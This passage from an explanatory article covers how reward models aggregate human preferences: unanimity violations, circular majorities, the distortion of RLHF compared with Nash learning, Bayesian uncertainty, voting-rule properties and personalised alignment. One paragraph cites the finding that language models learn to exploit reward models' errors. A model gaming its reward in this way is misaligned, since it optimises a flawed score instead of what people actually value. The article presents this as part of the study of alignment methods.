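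This problem matters more when the "voters" are principles than when they are human raters, because complete agreement among thousands of raters is rare. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, and an AI model compares responses according to them. With only two or three principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, unanimity is common. A response could be both less helpful and more harmful than another and still get the higher reward.

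Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity under suitable assumptions if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. No natural dataset looks like this, but a developer could move closer to it by choosing which pairs to compare. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, change the fitting method instead. They allow each response a small correction to its linear score and look for corrections that make the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so a developer can use only the linear part on new text. The method therefore also pushes the linear part towards the right order.

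On a real dataset of judgements about deliberation, their linear rewards violated unanimous and majority preferences 16 per cent less often than standard ones, so an ordinary fit makes some avoidable mistakes. These results do not show how often the large neural networks that companies use as reward models would reverse a unanimous preference.

Extra features can't help with circular majorities. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses in a circle, each preferred to the next by two to one. A reward model whose features don't distinguish two of the responses has to predict a tie between them. A model with enough features to separate all three also fails, because no three scores can produce a circle. Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the first kind of error and increase the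 second. In their own example, though, the best either model can do is to give all three responses the same score, so both fit equally badly. Adding a feature should not worsen a reward model's best possible fit if its scoring function is flexible enough, because the function can always ignore the feature. In their experiments, the fit was often best with an intermediate number of features, which probably reflects limited data or imperfect training.

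### How much welfare the comparisons can lose

Even with none of these faults, a reward model may favor responses that are bad for people on average, because comparisons contain little information about how much better one response is than another. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable average utility.

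They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where u is her own utility. The number η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. Take η = 5 and two responses:

| People | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.1 | 0 | 62% |
| 19% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Average | 0.081 | 0.19 | 50.5% |

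Response A narrowly wins the comparisons, so a model trained with a very large β would nearly always give A, although B is worth 2.3 times as much on average. The people who want B have ten times as much at stake as the others, but their choice probabilities are only about four times as far from 50 per cent as the others' are.

The best distortion that any method can guarantee comes from this levelling off. For very small differences in utility, the chance of choosing the better response rises by η/4 per unit. For the largest possible difference, 1, it rises by only σ(η) − ½ in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives

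(η/2) · (e^η + 1)/(e^η − 1)

The guarantee is 1.08 for η = 1, about 2.5 for η = 5 and about 5 for η = 10, so it gets worse as people choose more reliably. Someone with η = 10 almost never picks a much worse response over a better one, but her choices reveal almost nothing about how much worse it is.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can do better with one comparison per person, and that the standard method does worse:

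| Method | Distortion with no penalty for leaving the base model | Distortion with a limit on distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about η and a multiple of η² | Grows at least exponentially with η, or has no limit |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Best possible | About η/2 | About η/2 |

The entries describe what happens as η becomes large. RLHF's distortion is unbounded when the developer's choices of the two responses in a pair are correlated. All the figures are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data, so typical losses may be much smaller.

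Collecting more comparisons from each person would not by itself improve these guarantees. The same lower limit applies to any rule that satisfies a version of the Condorcet loser criterion, which forbids electing an alternative that loses to every other. RLHF and Nash learning both satisfy it. To use the extra data, the developer would have to be willing to choose a response like B, which most people vote against.

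### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning uses a model that predicts which of any two responses people would prefer, rather than one that scores each response. It treats training as a game between two language models. Both models respond to the same prompt, and the winner is the one whose response people are more likely to prefer. The developer looks for the model with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent.

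For a single prompt with no penalty, this model answers according to the maximal lottery. In the 60-vote election, it therefore answers a with probability 60 per cent, b with 25 per cent and c with 15 per cent.

Developers cannot calculate the lottery directly because an open-ended prompt has too many possible responses to list. They approximate it through self-play, training a model against opponents generated from its earlier versions. They penalise both players for moving away from the base model, and Halpern and colleagues report that the optimal guarantee still holds with this penalty.

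Nash learning handles repeated wordings better than RLHF. If voters treat four wordings of answer a as identical, the wordings share a's 60 per cent probability and the other answers keep theirs. But even a slight preference for one wording can still change the lottery.

The distortion bound is a good reason to prefer Nash learning when people want different things. But if the voters are estimating which policy cuts crime most, Nash learning has the same weakness as the maximal lottery. It has no error model, so it favours a even though b is more likely to be the best policy.

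### What a Bayesian treatment would add

RLHF developers use the Bradley–Terry likelihood without treating it as an assumption that might be false. It implies that all raters share one set of scores and that disagreement is noise. A Bayesian developer would state this assumption and check it. The model fits the 60 votes poorly. If we treat the 180 comparisons as independent, they are only about 4.5 times as probable under the best-fitting reward model as they would be if voters had tossed a coin for each one. Allowing for two value groups made the same ballots millions of times as probable as random voting did, but the standard method gives a developer no reason to look for those groups.

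Keeping the uncertainty would also change what the model learns. A 55–45 split among 100 raters and a 5,500–4,500 split among 10,000 both give an estimated gap of 0.20. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.20, so the true gap could easily be zero, while the second has a standard error of 0.02. If the developer's prior is that gaps are typically about 0.2 in either direction, shrinkage, as in Raj's formula for individual raters, halves the first estimate to 0.10 and leaves the second almost unchanged. With β = 10, the trained model would favour a by 2.7 to 1 in the first case and about 7.3 to 1 in the second.

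This matters because training searches for responses with high scores, and some responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) notes that reward models are especially uncertain about text unlike their training data, and that language models learn to exploit reward models' errors. A developer who knew which scores were little more than guesses could give them less weight.

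Measuring the uncertainty doesn't show whether the 45 per cent are mistaken or want something else. A Bayesian developer who thinks both explanations are possible has a reason to collect richer data, such as several linked answers from each person.

### Choosing the rule by its properties

Conitzer and colleagues would rather have developers choose an aggregation rule openly, by comparing the properties studied in social choice theory. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model is trained on the combined ranking. In another, the developer trains a model to predict any rater's scores from the rater's characteristics, simulates a representative population, and uses a formula chosen in advance to combine the predicted scores. In both proposals, aggregation is a visible step that the developer can replace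 without changing the rest of the training.

A visible step is useful because the choice of rule can change the result substantially. On the 60 votes, the Borda count, the single transferable vote and ranked pairs give three different rankings. An error model could support any of the three. Most of the people affected would find it easier to discuss whether repeated wordings should change the result than whether errors follow a Mallows distribution. Properties can also rule out bad methods when nobody knows how raters make mistakes.

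Properties alone don't determine a rule either. Arrow's theorem forces developers to give up at least one attractive property, and which one again depends on what the votes are for. Independence of clones is desirable in almost any setting, but the Condorcet criterion is better suited to raters who want different things than to noisy judges of a fact. Conitzer and colleagues themselves expect broader input to make answers to factual questions more accurate, as Condorcet argued.

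A good aggregation rule also does not guarantee a good model. The Borda count respects unanimity, but a linear reward model trained to imitate it may not. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model with desirable properties can still produce a language model without them, because training may magnify small differences between scores. Developers therefore need to test the finished model, however they chose the rule.

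### A model for each person

Gârbacea objects to training a single model on everyone's ratings. If 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats, the model will be direct and will serve the other 40 per cent badly every time. She proposes that language models learn each user's preferences instead, and cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. She says personalisation helps the minority without making the majority worse off, because nobody has to accept anyone else's preferred style.

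*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves that part of this benefit is available without learning each person's values. Its algorithm extends Nash learning to possibly overlapping groups that the developer lists in advance, such as language communities or professions. The trained model is given each user's groups and can answer members of different groups differently. After enough training, no single way of answering would beat the model, on average, within any group. The algorithm needs only one comparison per person. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, although small groups still require many raters overall.

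Every group then gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But if group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before. The result also depends on which groups the developer lists.

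Personalisation also has risks. Gârbacea discusses filter bubbles, models that lock users into their past values, and psychological manipulation. She proposes bounded personalisation, in which every model follows the same safety rules and adapts only within them. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems built for different groups could conflict.

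Personalising tone and length does not harm the majority, because these affect only the person who reads the answer. Personalisation can harm them when one user's answer affects other people, as with instructions for something dangerous or advice on how to deceive a neighbour. The shared safety rules have to cover these cases. People disagree about what the rules should be, and since every model must follow the same ones, someone still has to combine their views into a single decision.
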